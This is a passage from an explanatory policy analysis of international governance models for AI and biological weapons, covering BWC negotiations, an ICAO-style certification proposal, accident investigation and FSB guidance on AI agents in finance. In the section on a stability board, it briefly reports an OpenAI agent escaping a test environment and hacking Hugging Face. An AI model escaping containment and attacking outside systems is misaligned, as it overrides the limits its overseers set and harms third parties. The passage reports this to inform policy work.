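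The group had hoped to finish in December 2025, fifty years after the convention entered into force. But delegates went through the draft paragraph by paragraph and had reached only page 21 of 29 when time ran out. Russia spoke more often than any other country. Guthrie could not tell whether it wanted a better text or was using up the time. Iran kept proposing amendments that nobody else supported. At Canada's suggestion, Meyer began to drop any amendment with only one backer, on the grounds that "consensus here is not a veto – this is not the Security Council". This saved some time, but a single country could still block the final report by refusing to adopt it.

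The annual meeting of all BWC members was due to last three days the following week but closed after one day. Russia objected to the rules on observers, as it had in 2023 and 2024, and members could take only the procedural decisions they needed to meet again. *The BWC Working Group* (Guthrie, 2026) reports few significant advances on the first day of the extra session in February, but a lot of small movements towards agreement.

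### How consensus changed the proposals

The science mechanism would consist of a large group open to all members and a small committee of experts serving in a personal capacity. In August 2026 members agreed that the mechanism would report every year and compile its findings for each review conference. Some had wanted only the review conference, which meets every five years, to consider its reports. Yearly reports are a gain because the field moves quickly.

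The cooperation mechanism has been weakened more during negotiations. India recalled that the discussion had begun with a fund that all members would pay into. To get closer to consensus, negotiators made contributions voluntary, but then disagreed about who could contribute. Guthrie (2026), in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, reports that the United States opposed money from donors that are not BWC members, such as the European Union. The Netherlands warned that it would probably not contribute on its own if the EU could not. If this dispute continues, poorer countries may get a mechanism with very little money. Guthrie had already asked in 2025 whether the mechanism would attract any new funding or simply relabel projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

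The text on verification is also much less ambitious than the 2001 protocol. It would create another group, open to all members, to discuss possible measures for 20 days a year. Inspections would need a further agreement and far more money. At the August session the United States questioned the wording on legally binding arrangements, but by the end members had agreed on almost all the topics the new group could discuss.

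The longest-running dispute is over exports, in which sellers rely on Article III and buyers on Article X. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as still "deeply contested" after the August session, although members agreed on part of the text.

The figure of 93.5% makes the group look closer to success than it is, because the chair had set aside some of the hardest questions, including the role of consensus in the new bodies, and every agreed paragraph is provisional until members accept the whole report. The United States has also been an obstacle, along with Russia and Iran. It was the only country to oppose a compromise on geographical and gender balance among the scientific experts.

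UNODA has scheduled the last session for 7 to 11 December 2026. The annual meeting on 14 to 16 December is then supposed to set the dates of the next review conference, due in 2027. Meyer wants that conference to be able to put the group's decisions into effect at once, because if it only starts another process, the results might have to wait until the following conference in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

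According to Guthrie, some delegates have begun to talk privately about working through the Geneva Protocol instead. That treaty contains no promise of cooperation for states to dispute, and it could be a sensible framework for investigating attacks and providing scientific advice. But it covers only the use of biological weapons, so a new forum under it would do less to reveal a hidden programme.

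### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised most specialists because US administrations had avoided discussing verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

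Trump did not explain how the system would work, and the White House published no plan. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, gave the most detailed official account at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect attacks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification at the end, but did not connect it to AI. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a commentary by a longtime observer of BWC meetings, complains that the other American speakers hardly discussed verification either.

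The United States did not submit a working paper on the proposal to the December 2025 session. When the August 2026 session opened, the only paper submitted was from Iran, about attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. China had repeated its support for a legally binding protocol with verification in a November 2025 policy paper.

Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks BWC members should treat the speech as a political opening and not dwell on its technical weaknesses. He suggests offering American AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and for their declarations, which could appeal to a president who wants to export American technology. This might well produce more declarations, but it is much less clear that it would lead to verification, since the American government could take credit for distributing software without agreeing to inspections.

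### What AI could learn from the declarations

The more promising use of AI is to compare declarations with other information. Suppose a country declares four laboratories that work with dangerous microbes. Software could search scientific papers, procurement notices and satellite images, and find that scientists at a fifth institute have published several studies of anthrax. An official could then ask the government why the institute is missing from its declaration. People can do this without AI, but checking 117 declarations in several languages is a lot of work for an office of four people.

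Zakaria and Naik (2025) recommend this kind of cross-checking in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council. They would combine the declarations with the reports countries already make to the World Health Organization and under Security Council Resolution 1540, and look for warning signs such as unusual outbreaks, strange purchases and sudden pressure on hospitals. They propose judging countries on a scale from full compliance to deliberate violation, rather than as guilty or innocent, with room for those still building up their laws and institutions.

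The scale is useful because a poor declaration often reflects a shortage of staff. But it treats incompetence and bad faith as degrees of the same problem. A government with excellent laws and complete paperwork may be running a secret programme, and software that scores paperwork would give that government a high rating.

A search for warning signs would also produce many false alarms, for the same reason that inspections would. Hospitals fill up every winter, and a company that buys new fermenters may have a new product. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, wants measures to cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well. A wider search could catch more threats, but it would also produce more false alarms to investigate.

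AI cannot recover information that nobody recorded, so it may find no sign of a weapons laboratory that publishes nothing, buys its equipment through a hospital and looks like a warehouse from above. It also cannot settle what a laboratory is for when the same experiment could lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Intelligence agencies may hold better evidence, but *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (Guthrie, 2025) asks whether a shared system trained on classified material might leak it. Guthrie also doubts that governments would trust a system without seeing how it reached its conclusions. Russia is unlikely to accept an accusation from American software that it cannot examine, and the United States would probably feel the same about a Chinese system.

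Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can improve how member states collect and interpret information but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to. If software flagged a vaccine plant for importing far more growth medium than it needed, another member could ask questions under Article V, but the host government could refuse to let anyone in.

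## Certifying countries for AI: the proposal modelled on ICAO

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would assess how each country regulates AI. Countries that passed would limit trade with those that failed, whereas a BWC member loses no trade by keeping foreign experts out of a laboratory. They call the proposed arrangement jurisdictional certification because it certifies a country's regulatory system rather than a company or product.

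The twelve authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft, hoped governments could agree on the organization's structure within six months of a summit, but three years later it is still only a proposal.

### From a minimum standard to a trade ban

The founding governments would agree on minimum standards, and each would write them into its own law. Trager and colleagues suggest that a developer should need a licence to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, and should have to describe the data, hardware and training method to its national regulator in advance. Companies that train large models would need a separate company licence, which would depend on their security and their record of following the rules. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialized chips would need a licence too, and could not sell computing time to unlicensed developers. If a data centre reported a huge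 training job, the regulator could check whether a developer had declared it.

The IAIO would examine each country's laws and how well its regulator can enforce them. National officials would inspect the companies, so the IAIO would have less need to see developers' secrets.

Certified countries would allow imports of AI products only if every country in the supply chain was certified. They could also stop exporting AI chips and other specialized inputs to uncertified countries. Governments could still block chip exports to certified countries for other reasons, such as military rivalry.

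In a stricter version, a country would have to put these trade limits into its own law to earn a certificate. Governments often avoid the burden of punishing a rule-breaker and hope that others will do it. The stricter version would make punishment the default, and governments would have to agree to change the rules to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch and might unravel if one important market left. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests starting with a few major countries and letting the trade limits draw in the rest.

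### What comes from ICAO and what from FATF

| | ICAO | FATF | Proposed IAIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | Aviation law and safety oversight | Money-laundering law and its results | AI law and the capacity to enforce it |
| How it reports | Audit results and safety warnings | Evaluations, and lists of weak countries | A certificate |
| Who imposes the cost | Governments that choose to restrict airlines | Mainly banks | Certified countries, perhaps as a duty |

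Like ICAO, the IAIO would check governments, which would in turn check companies. It would also follow FATF in judging results as well as laws. FATF's assessors look at eleven "immediate outcomes", which makes it harder for a country to pass with a good statute that nobody enforces. FATF also works without a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as a way to align national rules on computing, such as a duty for cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

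The certificate has no real counterpart in aviation, where each government decides for itself how to treat a country like Mexico. An IAIO decision could trigger trade limits in every certified country at once, so governments would fight much harder over each decision.

Trager and colleagues support their plan with two statistics, neither of which shows that certification works. Airliner accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite enormous growth in traffic, but ICAO launched its audit programme only in 1999, more than fifty years into that period. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but this measures the adoption of rules, and the authors concede that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen.

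### How a country could lose its certificate

Suppose a country called Norland exports $6 billion a year in AI services and goods made with AI that its own companies trained. Its parliament passes a licensing law and sets up a regulator with 60 staff. The IAIO studies the law, interviews the staff, checks a sample of licence files and certifies the country.

Over the next three years half the staff leave for better-paid jobs at AI companies. A local developer trains a large model without a licence by splitting the work between two data centres. Each reports a job too small to attract attention, and nobody at the regulator adds them together. The IAIO discovers this at its next review and withdraws the certificate. Certified countries stop buying the affected products, and foreign chipmakers may no longer supply Norland's data centres.

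A rough estimate of the yearly damage is:

lost sales = affected exports × share sold to certified countries

If certified countries buy 80% of these exports, Norland loses $4.8 billion a year. If they buy only 5%, it loses $300 million. Suppose proper regulation would cost the government and its companies $400 million a year. Norland has a strong reason to rehire its inspectors at 80%, but at 5% it could save money by staying outside the scheme. This estimate leaves out the loss of chips, which would hurt more as Norland's hardware aged, and the chance of finding other buyers. The scheme would therefore need large markets among its founders.

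An AI scheme would also need a rule for products already in use. Under the proposed import standard, a model qualifies only if its developer trained it in a certified country. If models trained before the withdrawal still qualify, Norland can go on selling them for a year or two, and the penalty takes effect slowly. If they don't, a foreign hospital that relies on Norland's diagnostic software loses it immediately. The FAA avoided this kind of disruption by letting Mexican airlines keep their existing flights, and an AI scheme would probably need a similar exception.

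### Products that do not have to land

A Mexican airliner serving Houston has to land there, so US officials can refuse it entry. When Norland's developer runs its model at home and sells access over the internet, customs officers have no goods to stop at the border. Governments could still forbid their own companies to buy the service, and tell banks and app stores not to deal with the developer. Large companies would mostly obey. Individuals could get around a block, but they provide only a small part of the income that Norland wants to protect. The developer also controls a remote service, so it can change or switch off a dangerous model.

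It cannot do this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company in a certified country could copy Norland's model before the ban, adapt it and sell it under another name. A developer that gives its model away has no sales to lose from a ban, although it may still need foreign chips for its next model. Trager and colleagues recognize that far more people can run an advanced model than can train one, and expect export controls to adapt to software. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to govern models in use and found none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Users can also remove a model's built-in safeguards by training it further.

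*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) favours building controls into the chips, and argues that the main difficulty is getting countries to adopt them. It cites an American programme, begun in 2007, that lets approved foreign buyers receive sensitive goods without a separate licence for each shipment if they accept monitoring. The programme is a precedent for conditional access, but it approves individual buyers, not countries. Chip controls would also do little about models that people have already downloaded and can run on ordinary computers.

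So the penalty that worked on Mexico would work fairly well for commercial services and badly for free downloads.

### Immature standards, supply chains and trade law

Aviation authorities had decades of engineering practice to draw on for their standards. Trager and colleagues accept that there is much less for AI, and would certify countries only once governments agree on minimum rules. They want to settle the organization's structure first, so that it is ready when the standards are. They also think some tests, such as checking whether a model will give instructions for terrorism, are possible without secret knowledge.

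But the calculation threshold for a licence shows how quickly a standard could go out of date. If better methods cut the training needed tenfold, a model that once took 5 × 10²⁴ calculations would take 5 × 10²³ and fall below the threshold. To adjust the threshold, the IAIO would have to know how efficient the leading developers had become, which they might not want to reveal. Ansari adds that a developer can train a smaller model and get better results from it by using more computing each time it answers a question. Existing training thresholds, including the EU's 10²⁵, do not count this extra computing.

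A country's laws are easy to find, but they don't show whether its regulator has the staff to enforce them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already sorts countries into tiers from S to D for their rules on AI agents. Its section on cross-border cooperation, which covers the mutual recognition of certificates and market-access checks on foreign AI services, relies on public searches. A search will find Norland's licensing law but not the 30 unfilled posts at its regulator.

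Supply chains are a harder problem. Suppose a carmaker has 200 suppliers and each has an independent 1% chance of having used AI from an uncertified country. The chance that at least one has is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Trager and colleagues point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which tracks certified wood through every company that trades it, and to new methods of marking the origin of digital files. However, timber companies join the council's system partly because certified wood can sell for more, while a supplier that used forbidden AI has a reason to hide it. A brake also looks the same regardless of which model helped write its software. An import rule limited to AI services and products that contain a working model would be much easier to enforce.

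It would also be easier to defend under trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a government restrict trade to protect life, health or its essential security, as long as it does not discriminate arbitrarily. WTO judges may ask how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would do. Trager and colleagues expect their plan to pass if it reduces the risks, and WTO rules favour measures that follow international standards, which the IAIO could supply. Their argument is convincing for a ban on a model that helps people make weapons, but much weaker for a ban on cars whose designers once consulted an uncertified chatbot, because banning the cars would hardly make anyone safer.

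### Poor countries, armies and the largest developers

Many governments could not afford a regulator that understands frontier AI. The IAIO would offer to monitor companies for them and would help them build their own agencies. This is a good answer to the shortage of experts, which ICAO's audits have found in aviation too. But the home government would still have to punish offenders itself. A country with no frontier developers might also resent losing access to chips over rules that the founders wrote without it. Trager and colleagues would reserve board seats for such countries, which would give them a say in later standards but not the first ones.

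The plan exempts AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues think arms control would take too long, and note that American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, while the US government invested about $3 billion. The Chicago Convention also excludes military aircraft, but a bomber is easy to tell from an airliner, whereas an army and a bank can use the same AI model. A government could also put a company's project under its defence ministry to avoid needing a licence, and the IAIO would have no right to inspect it.

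The IAIO could in principle refuse a certificate to the United States or China, but the certified countries would then have to cut off AI services that many of their own companies depend on. Trager and colleagues rely on automatic enforcement to overcome this reluctance, since governments would have to act together to escape it. That should work against Norland, but if the United States were refused a certificate, nearly every member would want an exemption at the same time, and they would probably agree on one within days. The other members also couldn't easily threaten to withhold chips from a country whose companies design most of the best ones.

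To keep powerful countries in, the proposal would give them influence through a rule borrowed from the IAEA, which reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. It would also have American officials inspect American developers, which protects trade secrets but requires other countries to trust those officials, as they trusted the FAA on the 737 MAX. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency that would carry out inspections as well as set standards, and whose auditors might eventually run tests inside data centres. This would give other countries better evidence, but Trager and colleagues fear that inspectors would pass technical secrets to rivals.

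In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that governments will agree to preventive rules. He notes that the naval arms race continued for four years after the First World War and stopped in 1922 only because Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Certification does not give the United States and China a reason to enter an agreement, though it can make one harder to leave.

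### Investigating accidents without blame

Aviation has another practice that AI governance could adopt without certifying anyone. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, whose current edition is ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), sets out how states should investigate a crash. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent another crash. Courts may still decide who was at fault, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires their proceedings to be separate from the investigation.

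The country where a crash happened normally leads the investigation. Its investigators must be independent of the aviation authority, because the authority's mistakes may have contributed to the crash. They publish the basic facts within 30 days and aim to finish within a year, according to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026). If they need longer, they report on each anniversary of the crash. Countries with a direct connection to the aircraft, such as the one where the manufacturer assembled it, take part. A country that lost citizens may send an expert to visit the site and see the facts that investigators release, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

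Most near misses never lead to a full investigation, so aviation also collects confidential reports from people who saw something go wrong. In the United States, NASA runs this system for the FAA, so pilots can report their own mistakes to an agency that has no power over their licences. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the system as an example of how to encourage reporting.

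AI has no investigation process as independent as aviation's. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a system investigates its own serious incidents, and nothing specifically requires it to report its findings, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). This is like leaving Boeing to investigate the crash of a Boeing aircraft. A code of practice accompanying the Act sets higher expectations for the makers of general-purpose models.

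A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would come closer to the aviation model. It would create a five-member American board with no regulatory powers that could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings. The board would also collect anonymous reports of near misses. But ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a board for cybersecurity incidents, so it might not investigate a medical model that gives thousands of patients bad advice without a security breach.

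An airliner carries recorders built to survive a crash. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, deletes a company's accounts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators would need logs of what the agent did, documents about the system and access to it, and information on the tools it used. Unless the law requires the developer to preserve all of this, the developer may overwrite the logs and update the model before anyone asks for them. Reports alone are also not enough. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that the analysis of AI incidents is still in its infancy, and that basic questions remain open, such as which incidents developers must report.

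Annex 13 also relies on a crash having a location. If an American model running in an Irish data centre harms people in a Kenyan hospital, the evidence is outside Kenya. An AI version of the annex could let Kenya lead the investigation and oblige the United States and Ireland to hand over the logs. Companies might accept this more readily than inspections, since it would apply only after something had gone wrong and would not assign blame.

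### The aviation analogy in 2026

The latest case for an "ICAO for AI", made in November 2026, is based on how delegates in Chicago reached agreement in 1944. The United States wanted its airlines to fly freely, while Britain wanted an international authority to share out routes and regulate fares. The delegates never really settled this dispute and left landing rights to deals between pairs of countries, but they agreed on technical matters such as weather reports and pilot licences. Under this proposal, governments could likewise agree on common AI standards and no-blame reporting, and leave chip exports and access to computing to smaller groups.

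The 1944 approach is a more realistic starting point than the IAIO, but it is nearly the opposite plan. Trager and colleagues want to use trade to enforce safety, whereas the 1944 approach keeps the two apart so that a quarrel over trade does not block the safety rules. An AI body that followed it could spread good practice among willing governments but would have no obvious way to press the others. ICAO's standards gained much of their force decades later, when authorities in large markets began to check foreign regulators themselves.

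Critics doubt that countries share even the interest in AI safety that made the technical agreement possible in aviation. In the Straits Times article *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law in Singapore, says that nobody disputes the need for safe aircraft, but there is little agreement on how much priority safety should have in AI. He still favours a body like ICAO eventually, after the United States and China have taken the lead. In the same article, Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, recommends that the AI industry learn from accidents as aviation does, but warns it not to wait for a catastrophe before building a safety system.

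ICAO is also under more strain than its admirers tend to mention. Its legal director said in September 2026 that political disputes were taking more and more time away from work on standards, according to CAPA's *ICAO director of legal affairs* (2026). The next month, ICAO described countries' enforcement of its rules of the air as "inconsistent" (CAPA, *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'*, 2026). In *Do You Know What’s in Your Skies?*, Hinata-Yamaguchi (2025) thinks drones and self-flying aircraft are testing the whole system. If a body with eighty years of experience struggles to keep up with new kinds of aircraft, a new body would find it even harder to keep up with AI.

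## A stability board for AI: the FSB's own work and proposals to copy it

The FSB has had to deal with AI in finance, because banks use the technology and attackers can use it against banks. Two groups of authors have also proposed boards like the FSB for AI as a whole.

### Monitoring, and the arrival of Mythos

In 2024 the FSB named the main ways AI could threaten the financial system: heavy reliance on a few technology suppliers, models that react alike, cyberattacks, and bad models or data. In October 2025 it reported that national authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these dangers. Authorities defined AI differently and lacked comparable data, so they could not easily tell how many banks depended on the same supplier. The FSB suggested indicators they could collect but imposed no new requirements.

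In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Banks run on that software, and Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, then pushed for Anthropic to brief the board's members on the weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system, according to City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos*. National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats* reported that the FSB and Anthropic declined to comment.

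The planned briefing changed no rules, but it put the FSB in the unfamiliar position of having to ask a company, Anthropic, for information. Supervisors can order a bank to hand information over. JPMorgan, which FSB members supervise, was one of the few organizations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic had agreed at the White House's request not to distribute the model further. The bank therefore already had access while the FSB was still arranging a briefing.

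### The twelve sound practices

On 10 June 2026 the FSB published a draft of 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI. Four cover firm-wide governance, and the other eight cover managing an AI system from design to retirement. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, a law firm's guide by Freas, Werry and Simon, turns the practices into tasks for managers. For example, a bank's board should approve an AI strategy, and staff should keep an inventory of AI systems, rank them by risk, keep testing them, and plan for the loss of an outside supplier.

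The FSB did not intend the practices as an international standard. It also did not design them for the risks of frontier models, although some would help, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

The draft included examples from banks and insurers. One midsize bank used AI to draft credit proposals in 15 minutes instead of more than a day, but the tool extracted financial data with only about 80% accuracy, so people still had to check its output. A large bank built a new trading model, found that it did not consistently beat the old one, and postponed it. *Response to Consultation*, from Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that this was the only example of a firm holding back. It asked for examples of firms withdrawing systems after something went wrong.

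The FSB published the final version on 15 October. The changes reported in the press mostly concern AI agents. The draft had already recommended limits on what agents can do and human approval for risky actions, such as payments above a certain size, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. The final version calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear triggers that make an agent stop and ask a person, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

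The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms could adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". JPMorgan Chase had objected to that phrase in its comments on the draft, and other respondents may have too. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's new warning that agents "do not reason like humans" and reports its warning that their behaviour can change when they get new tools or prompts. This is an improvement, because a manager who has checked an employee's work for a year can reasonably check it less often, but a year of good work by an agent is little evidence of how it will behave once someone connects it to a new payment system.

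Supervisors will decide how much the practices matter. Freas and colleagues expect the practices to influence supervision although they are not binding. Better Markets fears that firms will pick from the "menu" only the practices they already follow. It asked the FSB to review the practices at least every 18 to 24 months. The FSB has promised to update them as necessary, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

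Recent US experience partly supports Better Markets' fear. When American bank regulators revised their guidance on models in April 2026, they left out generative AI and AI agents as too new, according to Better Markets. FSB members have often taken years to adopt detailed standards they had formally agreed on, so there is little reason to expect faster action on a voluntary text.

### When every firm makes the same mistake

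The most serious objection to the practices is that they address one firm at a time. Better Markets argues that the FSB understated the danger that many firms using similar models, trained on similar data, will buy and sell together. The FSB's draft mentioned this herding but treated it mainly as a side effect of shared suppliers.

An example supports the objection. Suppose 20 investment funds each use a model that wrongly decides to sell on 5% of trading days. If the mistakes are independent, an average of one fund sells by mistake each day, and the chance that ten or more do so on the same day is about 1 in 88 million. If all 20 funds use the same model, the average is still one, but on one day in 20 they all sell at once. An examiner who tested any single fund would find a 5% error rate in both cases.

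The funds could therefore follow all 12 practices and still together cause a crash. Only someone who can see every fund's model, or at least its trades, could notice the danger in advance. Better Markets wants supervisors to monitor how concentrated models, data and suppliers are across the sector, and to run joint exercises. For instance, a supervisor could give every bank the same imaginary fall in bond prices, ask each what its models would do, and add up the resulting sales.

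Better Markets' evidence is weaker than its reasoning. It cites an October 2025 crypto crash that led to about $19.3 billion of forced liquidations and wiped out some 1.6 million accounts within an hour. But trading platforms force a sale when a borrower's collateral falls too low, and each sale can push prices down and trigger the next one without any AI. Better Markets also says that algorithms make 60–70% of trades, but that figure has little to do with modern AI because it includes simple programs that have been in use for decades. Supervisors have good reason to look for correlated models, but nobody has yet shown how common they are.

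### Bailey's letter of August 2026

In a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors dated 28 August 2026, Bailey went beyond banks' own use of AI and wrote that frontier AI might "materially" alter the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" (Vasques, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, 2026). Attackers who can find flaws faster leave banks less time to fix them. Bailey told firms to prepare for more vulnerabilities and quicker patching, and to be able to rebuild important systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing on them (Regulation Tomorrow, *Risks arising from frontier AI models*, 2026).

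He also called on governments to make supporting the safe release of models "on a global basis" a priority, and wrote that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing the development and release of frontier models, according to The National (2026). In his view, differences between countries' laws and defences could themselves become a weakness, because an attack that begins in a poorly protected country can spread to others.

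Part of the letter dealt with a more traditional concern for the FSB. Bailey warned that AI companies and large cloud providers are investing in one another, so losses at one could spread to the rest and across borders. Financial supervisors can at least measure how much banks and funds have lent to these companies.

The letter created no obligations, but it put the release of frontier models, which the FSB had left out of its sound practices, before the finance ministers of the largest economies. The FSB (2026) said only that it was looking at what it could do within its mandate and expertise. When it sent the final practices to the G20 in October, it promised to keep working on the safe adoption of AI in finance, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026). That promise covers banks that use AI but not the developers whose releases worried Bailey.

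### Two proposals for a board

In 2023, Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI developer DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board to fill this kind of gap. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American research group, suggested a Forum on AI Risk and Resilience under the G20. The table compares the versions in Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) and SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*.

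| | Geotechnology Stability Board | Forum on AI Risk and Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Members | No list; national regulators and standard-setting bodies would support it | G20 members, other states that are home to large developers, and the developers themselves |
| Powers | To assess weaknesses and coordinate a response | To agree on standards for national regulators to apply, and to review those regulators |
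| Trigger for action | Disruption caused by AI, with no threshold | No emergency trigger; a member that breaks the standards faces market pressure |
| Role of companies | Close partners | Full members with a third of the votes |

### The Geotechnology Stability Board

The board would be one of three new bodies. A scientific panel would assess the risks of AI, and the United States, China and their largest technology companies would run an arrangement similar to arms control to stop dangerous systems from spreading. The stability board would deal with crises, such as a terrorist group using AI as a weapon.

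Eurasia Group justifies the companies' role by comparing them to systemically important banks, which it says help keep the financial system stable. But regulators single out those banks as dangers to the system. Banks comment on the FSB's drafts but do not sit on its Plenary. If large AI developers resemble the largest banks, that is a reason to supervise them more strictly rather than make them the board's partners.

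Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) also claims that bodies like the FSB operate "largely above normal politics". The FSB's history does not support this. Britain postponed its Basel III rules because the United States was late in adopting its own, and in 2023 the Swiss government set aside a resolution plan that foreign regulators had helped to prepare. An AI board would find it even harder to stay out of politics, since governments expect AI to affect military power.

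The missing trigger is a practical problem. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the board had existed, its members would first have had to decide whether the hacking of one company threatened global stability. They could then have usefully warned other countries and shared technical details, but they would have needed the American government or OpenAI to stop the tests. Swiss law, by contrast, let the financial regulator take over Credit Suisse once it judged the bank no longer viable.

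### A forum in which companies vote

SCSP gives much more detail. Its forum would have no treaty, because SCSP doubts governments would ratify one. It would work on three subjects: the misuse of generative AI by criminals and terrorists, social harms such as discrimination, and the use of AI by one state against another, for instance to influence its elections. SCSP wants China to join, partly to keep it from rallying other countries around rival rules.

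A country outside the G20 could join if it were home to a developer above a certain computing threshold. SCSP gives the United Arab Emirates as an example. The developers would join too. The states together would have twice as many votes as the companies, and a state's share would depend on how many of these developers it had, with a minimum of one vote:

state's share of all votes = 2/3 × its number of votes ÷ all states' votes

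Suppose the forum has 20 states and 12 companies, of which seven are American and five are Chinese. The United States then has seven of the states' votes, China has five and the other 18 states have one each, which makes 30. If the companies divide their third of the total equally, the shares are:

| Voters | Share of all votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 15.6% |
| Seven American companies | 19.4% |
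| China | 11.1% |
| Five Chinese companies | 13.9% |
| 18 other states together | 40.0% |

SCSP wants the voting system to keep governments dominant, and as a group they would be. But each company would have 2.8% of the vote, more than the 2.2% held by Brazil and each of the other 17 states in its category. SCSP does not specify what majority a decision would need. If it were two-thirds, the American government and American companies could block any decision by voting together, since they would hold 35% of the vote. They might not always agree, though. An American company could vote with its Chinese competitors against a costly safety test that the American government wanted.

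The case for giving companies votes is that they know the technology best and would find it harder to reject rules they had helped to pass. Yet they can share their knowledge without a vote, as JPMorgan did when it commented on the FSB's draft. A vote would let them decide how strictly they are regulated. To limit corporate influence, SCSP proposes that governments pay most of the costs. It also proposes an advisory committee of academics and civil society groups to balance the companies, but the committee would not vote.

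The forum would rely on peer review and markets to enforce its standards. SCSP expects businesses to leave countries that break the rules, or to invest less in them, and points to what happened to foreign investment in Pakistan after FATF put it on its grey list. However, banks are wary of listed countries partly because their own regulators can fine them for handling criminal money. A company that buys AI services from a badly regulated country faces no such penalty unless its government creates one. The company may prefer a country with weak rules if services there are cheaper.

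### What AI authorities can order

FSB members can demand a bank's records, raise its capital requirement and, if necessary, take it over or close it. A stability board for AI would need members with comparable powers over developers, but few governments have an authority that would qualify.

The European Commission comes closest. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so the Commission has had little time to use them. In China, companies must pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. The authorities use this process to control political content as well as to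 check safety.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation have experts who test frontier models, but both get access through voluntary agreements and neither can order a developer to do anything. The American government can still pressure a company, as it did when it asked Anthropic not to distribute Mythos further. Other countries cannot plan around such pressure, because no published rule specifies when Washington will use it or what it will ask for.

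So the EU has the strongest legal powers over American models, although their developers are based elsewhere. The European Commission can keep an unsafe model out of Europe, but it has no authority over what an American company trains or uses only in the United States. The FSB is in a better position because its members include the home regulators of all the largest banks, which have legal authority over those banks.

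AI authorities also have nothing like a capital ratio. A supervisor worried about a bank can make it hold more capital long before it fails. An AI regulator could require more tests or tighter security, but there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to causing serious harm, so a board has no obvious threshold at which to expect its members to act.

### The network of institutes

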